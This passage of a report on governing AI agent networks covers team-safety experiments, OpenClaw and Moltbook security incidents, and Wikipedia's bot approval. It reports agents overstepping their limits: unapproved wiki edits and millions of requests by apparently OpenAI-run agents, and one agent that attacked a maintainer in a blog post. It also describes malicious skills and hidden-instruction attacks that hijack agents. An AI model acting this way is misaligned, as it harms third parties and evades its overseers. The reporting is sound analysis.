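One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them,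 which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated nobody else.

With some models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the two weakest models. In a second task, agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A test of a single agent, or of a team on another task, is therefore of little use for predicting how a team will behave.

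Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The coders worked on their own modules and often never ran the finished program on real patient data. When they noticed that it missed patients, they were less likely than a single agent to fix the problem. Some said another agent should deal with it, and others argued it needed no fixing.

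The researchers tried several remedies. They had agents review one another's code, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. They also gave the team a group chat, and in another version told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap in the sepsis task. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. They also had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before it assigned the work. The table shows how far the main changes raised the safety score, averaged across models, in percentage points:

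| Change from the ordinary team | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable. The lead made a large difference to the sepsis program but hardly any to the recommender, where the document did more. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical conduct score of teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's. With most of the other models, the gap between the team and the single agent was smaller to begin with.

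The lead's role existed only in the agents' instructions. Coders could already edit files in the shared workspace, so the role mainly gave the lead a duty and permission to act outside its own module. The security agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' software task had no such permission. A prompt was enough because the agents, unlike the firms in the Cournot market, had no competing interests.

To test their explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether at least one agent in each run had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9. On the recommender, the advantage fell only from 12.4 to 10.4, so most of that gap must have another cause. Even the sepsis result does not prove the explanation, because the researchers could not assign these behaviours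 at random. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

The single agent is also only a reference point. A program can always catch more sepsis cases by treating more patients, but that costs more money. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that a well-informed single agent strikes the right balance between catching cases and limiting costs, but a hospital might disagree. The researchers tested only Claude models.

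Review can also do harm if the reviewer is too hard to satisfy. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) turned seven historical forms of government into ways of organising agents and tested them on everyday office tasks with three models. An organisation based on China's Tang dynasty, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, scored 88.2% with MiniMax M2.5 but only 27.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Kimi K2.5, agents ran out of steps on 18 of 23 tasks because the reviewer kept rejecting the plan. An organisation of seven voting agents, based on Athenian democracy, never came first. Fei and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, so the results do not show which organisation best keeps agents within rules. They also ran each combination only once.

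### What can be compared

Across the experiments, adopting a rule was only part of governing. Agents wrote penalties that no one applied, and teams had safety goals that no member took responsibility for checking. Results were better when software carried out a decision or when one agent had a definite duty. The rule "Contribute 10 tokens" also worked as plain text, but it told each agent exactly what to do. Every study that varied the model found that the choice of model had a large effect, which supports Chen's advice to repeat tests when the model changes.

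Beyond this, the approaches are hard to rank. In all three public goods games where any player could punish, punishment cost one token and took away three, but other rules differed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents had a separate budget for sanctions and could also give rewards, which they greatly preferred to punishment. Niranjani and colleagues' agents paid for punishment out of their own wealth, could not reward anyone, and faced elimination if they became the poorest. Teo's agents had neither rewards nor elimination. Even if the models had been the same, these differences could explain why one group of agents punished heavily and another hardly at all.

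The studies also measured success differently. Catching sepsis cases is good for patients, while contributing to a pool is good only if the multiplier is above one. The agents' goals differed too. Ng and Shen told their agents to be selfish, Srinivasan and colleagues gave theirs a common goal, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggested no goal at all. An institution that helps selfish agents trade may not help agents that already share a goal.

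Votes among agents also do not by themselves establish the consent of the people they affect. In the fishery and the public goods game, the result affects only the agents who vote, but a scheduling agent votes on rules that bind its principal and may affect people who have no agent in the discussion. A vote by the assistants' agents for the quorum of four could count as the assistants' consent only if the assistants had authorized the agents to decide and could later challenge the result.

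## OpenClaw and Moltbook: an open network of agents with little governance

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which agents took part, what they could do and which rules applied. Nobody decides this for OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can install to run a personal agent. Users extend their agents with instructions written by strangers and can sign them up to Moltbook, a social network for agents. Few rules covered any of this when OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. The people in charge added most of the rules after something had gone wrong, and these worked best where one operator controlled the whole system.

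### From a weekend project to a foundation

OpenClaw is the program that ran the scheduling agents in Chugh and colleagues' experiments. It runs on its owner's computer, where it can execute shell commands, change files and send network requests (VirusTotal, 2026). The owner gives it tasks through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, built it as a weekend project and launched it in November 2025. He first called it Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot, and settled on OpenClaw after a trademark request.

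Owners can teach an agent new tasks by installing skills, which are small packages built around a file of written instructions. Most users get them from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. The agent follows the instructions using its own access to the owner's files and accounts, so a skill can do damage with hardly any code. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared dated copies of the registry and found that it grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, but had reached only 68,096 by mid-July. Public interest in OpenClaw peaked in March and had cooled substantially by the end of August, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* (Franzen, 2026).

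Moltbook opened in January 2026. It looks like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes, but only agents are supposed to post.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and, as Willison (2026) reported, planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. That foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* lists OpenAI and the University of Michigan among the foundation's donors. Red Hat became a sponsor in September to support governance and runtime security, as Watt (2026) explained in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. The foundation convenes councils on subjects such as agent identity, but Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Moltbook is a separate business that may now belong to Meta. ClawBeat's *dont Show HN* (2026), an item on a news aggregator, calls it "Moltbook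 (Meta)".

### The exposed tokens

Moltbook's founder said publicly that he had not written a single line of its code and had left this to AI. Within days of the site becoming popular, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's public code contained a key to the database. Making this key public is normal with Supabase, the service that hosted the database, as long as the operator also sets rules for which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to the whole database.

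The database held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to their owners' OpenAI accounts. A token works like a password, so anyone who copied one could post as the agent it belonged to. Visitors could also edit existing posts without a token. Agents read these posts and may act on them, so an attacker could have reached thousands of agents by hiding instructions in a popular post.

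Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer late on 31 January, and the last table was secure a little over three hours later. The repair took four rounds of changes because the first ones blocked reading but left writing open. It was quick because one operator controlled the database and could set rules there that applied to every user at once. However, the repair could not undo any earlier copying or cancel any stolen tokens, and Wiz's timeline does not mention that the tokens were replaced.

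The missing rule was a single configuration setting, and nobody was responsible for checking it before the site opened. Wiz found the problem within minutes by browsing the site like an ordinary user. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found it independently.

### The malicious skills

ClawHub's problem was harder to repair. In early February, the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign and came with instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which was a program that steals data from Apple computers. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a later count of 1,184 packages from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish, and nobody reviewed a skill before it appeared.

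OpenClaw responded within days by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill. *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal for Skill Security* explains that the registry computes a fingerprint of each package and looks it up in VirusTotal's existing records. If there is no earlier analysis, the registry uploads the package, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they would do. The registry approves skills that the model rates as benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can use ordinary language to instruct an agent to do harm.

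Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two used the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign. In mid-May, the registry passed one and had no verdict on the other. Another skill hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

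The remaining two skills contained no ordinary malware. One was presented as a financial adviser. Whenever the owner asked a question, its instructions had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list after installation, and a daily scan of the package would not detect the change. The other skill had agents pool their cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, which let the publisher buy a new token cheaply before the agents got any.

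ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Removal therefore works when somebody notices a problem, but five cases aren't enough to estimate how many others went unnoticed. Ordinary users do little to help find them. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the skills they studied had neither a star nor a comment, although 85% of those they could read contained signs of sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or using the network.

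Xiong and Zhang also tested the scanners against human judgement. By June, ClawHub displayed results from VirusTotal, a scanner based on a language model, and a static-analysis program that inspects the files without running them. Two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing these results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 skills raised a concern that deserved human review. The percentages below are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the sample came:

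| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns that it flagged | Share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. They also flagged concerns about privacy or money that involved no malicious intent, so these figures are not malware detection rates. The 276 skills may not represent the whole registry, because they were the only ones whose files exactly matched an archive from March.

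All three scanners returned results for 61,990 skills, nearly the whole registry. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove 39% of these skills, while requiring all three to agree would remove less than 1%. The scanners also rarely rate a skill malicious, the verdict that leads to blocking. The language model rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. Under the February rules, a suspicious skill stays available with a warning, so this governance layer mostly advises users.

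ClawHub's own program, ClawScan, combines the three results with information about a skill's origin into one verdict, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). A single verdict is convenient for users but hides disagreement between the scanners. Xiong and Zhang would prefer the registry to show what each scanner examined and whether a person has reviewed the skill.

False alarms created a need for appeals. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger reported that the team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month. About 460 were from authors who wanted a new scan because the software had wrongly marked their work as suspicious. The firms in the Cournot market had no way to appeal. But outside scrutiny has become harder. While Xiong and Zhang were collecting data, the public archive of skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments.

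### Agents that strangers could reach

Many owners of OpenClaw agents also left their agents' control panels open to the internet, a mistake that no registry could catch. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the security company SecurityScorecard had found exposed panels at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 agents as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the owner's machine. The attacker then has the same access as the agent, including to email and cloud accounts.

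SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed agents in the first day of scanning. Such counts usually fall after a warning as people install fixes, but this one kept rising because new users joined faster than existing ones secured their machines. SecurityScorecard sells protection against such risks and so has an interest in publicising them, but the flaws were real. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes one from late January that let a malicious website steal a user's token and take full control of the agent.

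OpenClaw's developers fixed flaws like this, but first they had to find them among many invalid reports. Between 10 January and 30 April, they received 1,309 security reports, published 535 and dismissed 746 as invalid. Many of the invalid reports described intended behaviour, such as an agent's ability to run commands. To sort the reports, the developers wrote down which boundaries OpenClaw is supposed to protect and treated only breaches of those boundaries as flaws.

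A fix protects an agent only after its owner installs it. Moltbook's operator could change one database for everybody, and ClawHub can delete a skill from its registry, but no one can reconfigure tens of thousands of private computers. The network therefore lacked both a responsible body and a safe way for people who had never run a server to get started. SecurityScorecard's counts date from the first months of 2026, so they can't show whether later versions reduced the exposure.

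Those later versions offer much more control. OpenClaw 2.0, from the end of August, has role-based permissions, approval steps, audit records and stronger sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach on the computer. By October, the documentation for *v2026.10.1* had pages on policy as code, identity and provenance. These features mainly serve companies that share agents among employees. Their administrators can require everyone to use the features, while a person running an agent at home has to choose to.

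### One trusted person per agent

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) started a dispute about what OpenClaw is supposed to protect against. Twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents and found serious failures, including impersonation. Steinberger objected that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad access to their machines and used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. In his view, OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent", and anyone who shares an agent with people they distrust also gives them the agent's access.

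The objection is partly fair, because a deliberately unprotected agent can't show how often a protected one would fail. But the study is still relevant to owners who switch protections off. Steinberger's rule is also hard to follow on an open network. An agent on Moltbook may have one trusted owner, but it reads text from thousands of strangers, and a skill brings a stranger's instructions directly into its work.

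The rule protects the owner, but an agent can also harm other people. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw. In response, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison, who described the case, thought the agent had acted autonomously. Shambaugh had no arrangement with the agent's owner, and a setting on the owner's computer gives someone in his position no way to complain. Chugh and colleagues' social harness would at least tie such a message to a principal.

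### Who was acting on Moltbook

Readers of Moltbook often cannot tell whether a post comes from an agent or a person. The database that Wiz examined listed only 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A short program could register millions more, and a person could post under an agent's name by sending an ordinary web request. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz's head of threat exposure had concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of agents to owners does not establish this on its own, because someone who registers 88 agents may leave them all to post unattended. But it does make the number of registered agents a poor measure of how many independent participants there are.

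Researchers have looked for better evidence in the timing of posts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, and interprets this as a sign that people often trigger the posts. Li, in a study summarised in *MoltNet* (2026), used timing to separate human-influenced from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the viral episodes. But timing is indirect evidence, because OpenClaw often runs on a personal computer and an agent may also fall silent when its owner closes the laptop.

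Where agents do act on their own, they seem to cooperate poorly. In Yee and Sharma's observational study of the network, *Molt Dynamics* (2026), about 90,704 of more than 770,000 registered agents, or 12%, were active during the period analysed. Yee and Sharma found signs of specialised roles and shared norms, but only 6.7% of attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded. Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026) calls this modest but statistically detectable, and notes that the measurement was cross-sectional, so it can't show whether agents were improving. The low rate also can't show that missing rules were to blame, since honest agents often failed at Chugh and colleagues' scheduling tasks too.

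Other studies examined whether the agents were forming a society. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the average content of posts settled quickly, but agents remained diverse, none stayed influential for long, and they reached no lasting consensus. The study attributes this to the lack of a shared social memory. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the same statistical regularities as in human online communities. These findings can both hold, since agents can produce humanlike patterns of activity without reaching consensus.

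Agents showed traces of informal rule enforcement. Manik and Wang (also summarised in *MoltNet*) found that posts telling agents to do something were more likely than other posts to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour. An agent that ignores such a warning faces no consequence, and in the early months a banned owner could have registered another agent.

### Ruan's sixteen institutions

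Ruan argues that the exposed tokens, malicious skills and open control panels were "symptoms of an institutional vacuum". To show what was missing, Ruan uses a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every viable social system has to perform four functions:

- Adaptation means obtaining and distributing resources, which is the work of an economy.
- Goal attainment means setting collective aims and pursuing them, which is the work of politics.
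- Integration means coordinating members, settling disputes and enforcing norms.
- Latency means preserving the values on which the rest depends and passing them on.

In Parsons's scheme, values guide norms, norms limit political decisions, and those decisions direct the economy. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, where a setting that uses almost no energy controls a furnace that uses a lot. For agents, human values would be the setting.

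Each of the four functions also needs all four within it, which gives sixteen institutions. The economy, for example, needs a body that manages production, which for agents includes certifying skills. Integration needs something like courts. Ruan then asks four yes-or-no questions about each institution, one for each function, for a total of 64. They cover whether the institution has infrastructure, working mechanisms, coordination with other institutions and a basis in shared norms.

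Using public documents, Ruan found that OpenClaw and the services around it had at most 19% of these, about 12 of the 64. Different scoring choices gave between 17% and 30%. None of the sixteen institutions coordinated with the others or had a basis in shared norms, so all the positive answers concerned infrastructure and mechanisms. Politics and the preservation of values scored lowest. Ruan also argues that fully implementing five existing frameworks, including Singapore's framework for AI agents and the EU's AI Act, would still leave gaps and no coordination between institutions.

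The precision of these figures is somewhat misleading. Ruan is the only author, so the scores depend on one person's reading of the documents, and someone else might answer many of the 64 questions differently. The range from 17% to 30% covers alternative choices within the scheme, but not disagreement about whether these are the right questions. Ruan found the same gaps in other agent infrastructure, such as payment and messaging protocols, and concludes that OpenClaw's newness doesn't explain them. That comparison used the same checklist, so it can't confirm that the checklist is sound.

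Yes-or-no questions also don't measure how well an institution works. ClawHub began scanning skills in February, and it would get the same "yes" for checking them whether its scanners found a fifth of the problems or all of them. A higher score would therefore not necessarily mean fewer malicious skills.

Parsons's theory is disputed. It assumes that the parts of a society tend to fit together, but the publishers of malicious skills treat every institution as an obstacle to get around. Ruan accepts this objection and replies that the scheme is a "design specification, not a behavioral prediction". The scheme lists which institutions to build, and other methods, such as penalties and cryptography, have to make them withstand attack. This defence is reasonable, because a checklist can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. For example, this checklist might have prompted Moltbook's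 founder to make someone responsible for security.

But Ruan also predicts that a society without these institutions will show "predictable failure modes". The incidents provide little support for this. A missing database rule exposed Moltbook's tokens, and a careful founder could have set that rule without any of the sixteen institutions. Malicious skills fit the theory better, because ClawHub lacked a body to certify what people published. Even so, older registries have similar trouble. In late 2025, attackers took over accounts on npm, a long-established registry of JavaScript packages, and inserted malicious code.

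Ruan describes evidence that would count against the stronger claim that all sixteen institutions are necessary. For example, a network might sustain cooperation and stay aligned with human values with fewer than eight of them, spread over at least three of the four functions, or several networks might remain stable with one function missing. Testing the claim would require comparing many networks over time, with people other than Ruan scoring them. OpenClaw is a single case, and Ruan scored it after the incidents had happened.

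## Wikipedia's approval process for bots

Anyone who installs OpenClaw can start an agent without asking permission, but Wikipedia's volunteers have required approval for automated editing for more than twenty years. A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages without a person deciding on each change. Bots repair links, archive old discussions and undo vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) reports that bots made about 15% of all edits across the encyclopedia's language editions in 2014. Most bots do one narrow job and are far less capable than language-model agents. But they also act on their own, belong to many different people and work on the same pages, so Wikipedia has long experience with governing such programs, a problem that is new elsewhere.

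### Permission for one task at a time

On the English Wikipedia, an operator needs permission from the Bot Approvals Group for each task a bot performs. Its members are volunteers with experience of running bots, and other editors approve them after a public discussion. Under the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that editors want it done. Anyone can comment. A member of the group then usually allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes. If the trial goes well and the task has enough support, the group approves it. Otherwise the group can extend the trial or decline the request.

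Approval covers only the stated task. A bot with permission to remove deleted categories from articles, for example, needs new permission to remove deleted files. Each bot must edit from its own account, which must identify the operator. The operator has to answer complaints and repair any damage. Bots normally stay below 20 edits a minute, and those doing non-urgent work should run slowly enough for people to review their edits.

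Any administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, can immediately block a bot that lacks approval or goes beyond it. The English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators when Geiger and Halfaker described the system in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). Operators can appeal a refusal on a public noticeboard, where other editors can also ask for an approved bot to be reviewed again.

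Discussing whether a task is wanted is a deliberative layer, while the group, blocks and appeals form an institutional one. Most of this is enforcement, because an unapproved program can still log in and edit until someone notices and blocks it.

The group has existed in some form since 2004, and disputes have shaped the rules around it. Geiger and Halfaker describe a case on the German Wikipedia in which a developer extended a bot beyond its approved task, and the community had to resolve the resulting controversy. The English policy warns that agreements among a few people on a little-read page have often caused trouble once other editors heard of them, so it encourages operators to announce their requests where affected editors are likely to see them. Editors also widened the approval requirement for mass-produced articles to cover other pages meant for readers, such as most categories.

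### Addbot's request

A request from 2013 shows how smoothly the process can go. The English article on Japan used to contain a hidden list of links to the articles on Japan in other languages. Every language edition kept such lists, and dozens of bots updated them. Then Wikidata, a central database, began to store the links for all editions, which made the lists redundant.

On 14 February 2013, Adam Shoreland, an employee of the German Wikimedia association, asked for permission to have his program Addbot remove links from Wikipedia articles. It was his 32nd request for this bot. Addbot would look up each article in Wikidata and delete only the links that Wikidata also held. Members of the Bot Approvals Group discussed the plan and approved a full run within two days. Shoreland also obtained approval from other language editions, and a global approval for editions too small to have their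 own process. He set up a public page showing where and when the bot would run. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots on the English Wikipedia, and nobody raised a major objection.

This case was easy because the operator was well known and the program could check each deletion against a database. Other requests can stall when editors disagree. Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied requests on Wikidata in *Approving Automation* and found that its community sometimes held back urgently needed bots because editors could not agree on how to implement them.

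A trial also has to deal with mistakes that no database can catch. ClueBot NG uses a neural network to identify vandalism, and Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) records complaints from its second trial. The bot had undone one legitimate edit, apparently because it did not recognise the codes that web pages use for colours, and someone replied that this would be fixed. Another editor, whose work the bot had wrongly removed, found the warning harsh and did not realise that the removal could be reversed. The editor also worried that trying again would make the bot more suspicious. Reversing an edit is technically simple, but newcomers may not know how, or may give up.

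### Whether the bots were fighting

Someone who saw only the edit log might mistake Addbot's work for an attack on other bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues used the log to study conflict, although their data end before Addbot's run. They collected all edits from 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010 and counted reverts, in which an editor cancels someone's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. Over the ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while the average for humans was 3. Bots averaged 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese edition.

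Bots edit far more than people do, so these totals don't show that bots are more prone to conflict. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The pattern of reverts over time is better evidence. Among pairs that had exchanged more than five reverts, pairs of bots tended to go back and forth more evenly than pairs of people, and some exchanges lasted for years. Most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the disagreement probably arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

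Geiger and Halfaker disputed this interpretation. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016 and checked how quickly each one came and whether the other bot responded. After 93.2% of the 244,793 reverts in English articles, the same two bots never reverted each other on that page again. The median time between an edit and its revert was 138 days, and a bot that changes a page after four months is probably updating it. They then read the discussions behind selected cases and classified the rest using the notes that bots attach to their edits. They found some real conflicts but concluded that the great majority of reverts were routine work like Addbot's.

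The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues tracked each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker counted reverts page by page. If one bot undoes another's edit on the Japan article, and the second later undoes the first's edit on the Estonia article, the two have reverted each other, but there has been no back-and-forth on either page. The studies also cover different periods, and reverts between bots peaked in 2013, when Addbot and others were removing old links. On English articles, the median time before one bot reverted another's edit rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 in 2016. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that stronger bot policies may be part of the reason, which would mean real conflicts were more common in the early years.

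Geiger and Halfaker have better evidence about what the reverts meant, because they examined why bots made them. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code for others to check. Their results can't show how much the approval process helped, because there was no similar encyclopedia without one to compare with Wikipedia. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves believed that the conflict had ended once Wikidata took over the links. If so, much of the improvement came from a technical change that gave the bots one shared list to maintain.

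An automated monitor that treated every revert between bots as a violation would have stopped Addbot. People could tell that Addbot's edits were useful because its approval request explained what they were for.

### Language-model agents arrive

Wikipedia's editors first wrote rules about AI text with human contributors in mind. In August 2025 they allowed articles that appeared to come from a language model to be deleted without the usual week of discussion. In March 2026 they banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from another edition. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* gives the vote as 40 to 2. To help apply these rules, a filter introduced in December 2025 checks for signs of AI-generated text, and since September 2026 the editing software has warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's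 metadata.

Shortly before the March ban, an account called TomWikiAssist began creating articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent listed "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" among them. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers who check new articles recognised the style on 6 March. When they raised the matter, the account replied that it was an agent running on Claude through OpenClaw. ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, an editor, then blocked it under the rule against unregistered bots. According to Gizmodo, the agent later wrote on its blog that the block was fair because it had not applied for approval.

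One editor had also posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding. The agent went silent the first time, but when an editor tried the string again several days later, the agent kept posting and drafted a complaint about the editor's conduct. Based on records of changes to the agent's code, the operator appears to have altered the software in between. The string worked only until the operator changed the software, whereas the block on editing articles remained effective because Wikipedia controls its own accounts.

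The old bot policy was therefore sufficient grounds for stopping the agent once editors had found it, but finding such agents is harder. Wikipedia's rules treat very fast or large-scale editing like bot editing even when a person does it, but The Wikipedian points out that an agent can work at a human pace. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which was ignoring warnings and using home internet connections to disguise its origin. Administrators blocked that account too, but other agents may have gone unnoticed.

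The rules also give operators little reason to apply. Under the bot policy, an unsupervised bot should not make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. Exceptions require evidence that the bot will not make context-related mistakes, or the community's agreement to let it run unsupervised. An agent that writes whole articles would have had little chance of approval even before the ban. Lebleu told reporters that the editors had been lucky with TomWikiAssist, because other agents have an incentive to hide. A strict rule protects the encyclopedia from bad text, but it also discourages operators from disclosing their bots, and the approval process depends on that disclosure.

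In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported a larger case in which agents that it believed OpenAI had operated made edits that no community had approved. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) says that none of the edits were on pages visible to general readers and almost all were tests. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly to fetch data from other websites through it, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The agents also made millions of requests for information and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's search service. The Foundation said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

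The bot policy offers limited protection against this kind of harm. It requires approval for actions that leave a record on the wiki, such as edits and uploads, but reading pages leaves no edit for volunteers to inspect or reverse. The policy also forbids bots to copy large parts of Wikipedia page by page, but the people who run the servers have to enforce that rule. The Foundation began its investigation after other organisations reported similar agents, and published its findings about five months after the outage.

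### What the process depends on

Wikipedia can do much of its governance after a bot has acted because its software keeps earlier versions of every page. If a faulty bot makes 20 edits a minute and nobody notices for an hour, it will have made 1,200 bad edits, but once somebody blocks it, another program can restore the pages. The damage to the text is temporary, though readers may have seen false information and volunteers will have lost some time.

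If the café owner's agent instead placed 1,200 orders at €30 each, it would spend €36,000. A complete log would help her prove what happened, but it wouldn't get the money back. She would have to ask suppliers to cancel, and some would already have shipped the coffee. An agent that spends money therefore needs more control before it acts, such as a spending cap or a person's approval for large orders. A delay before payments become final would make orders reversible for a while, but that only helps if somebody checks them during the delay.

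A Wikipedia block also works because every edit must pass through Wikipedia's servers. If an agent works across many websites, each site can block it only there, and the part of its activity visible on any one site may look harmless. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents that left messages for one another on small wikis and text-sharing sites. The operator could have stopped them everywhere, but it was outside researchers who found the activity.

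Even a wiki with a full edit history needs people to monitor it. Agents made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers could later reconstruct the deleted pages from the wiki's history, but no active community was there to step in at the time. Wikipedia has such a community, but its volunteers have limited time, and a language model can write an article much faster than a person can check its sources.

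Finally, the process relies on operators who can be found and who care about their standing. Shoreland had made 31 earlier requests under the same bot account, and misusing Addbot would have put that record at risk. An operator who hides behind a new account risks only that account. Having the agent name its operator doesn't fully solve this problem. When TomWikiAssist did so unprompted, editors had an unverified claim about a private person, and Wikipedia has a rule against revealing contributors' identities.

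Some of these conditions can be recreated elsewhere. A payment provider, for example, knows who holds each account, handles every purchase made through it and can refuse the next one. It could stop a café's agent the way an administrator blocks a bot, even when the agent buys from many websites. But it usually sees only the amount and the seller, so someone at the café would still have to judge whether the order made sense.

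## Public deliberation over a model's rules

Wikipedia's editors discuss what a bot may do, and administrators can block it if it does something else. AI companies have also begun asking members of the public how their models should behave, but those people can't block a model. Their judgment affects it only if the company turns that judgment into rules and trains the model to follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this and published enough detail to show where in the process a public decision can fail to affect the model.

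### Asking the public for rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked 1,002 US adults in 2023 to help write rules for a chatbot. A survey company recruited participants to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participation was also limited to people who had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.

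Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing rules. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

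Participants could not reply to each other, so the process was closer to a poll with write-in options than to a debate. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion in future.

### Agreement across opinion groups

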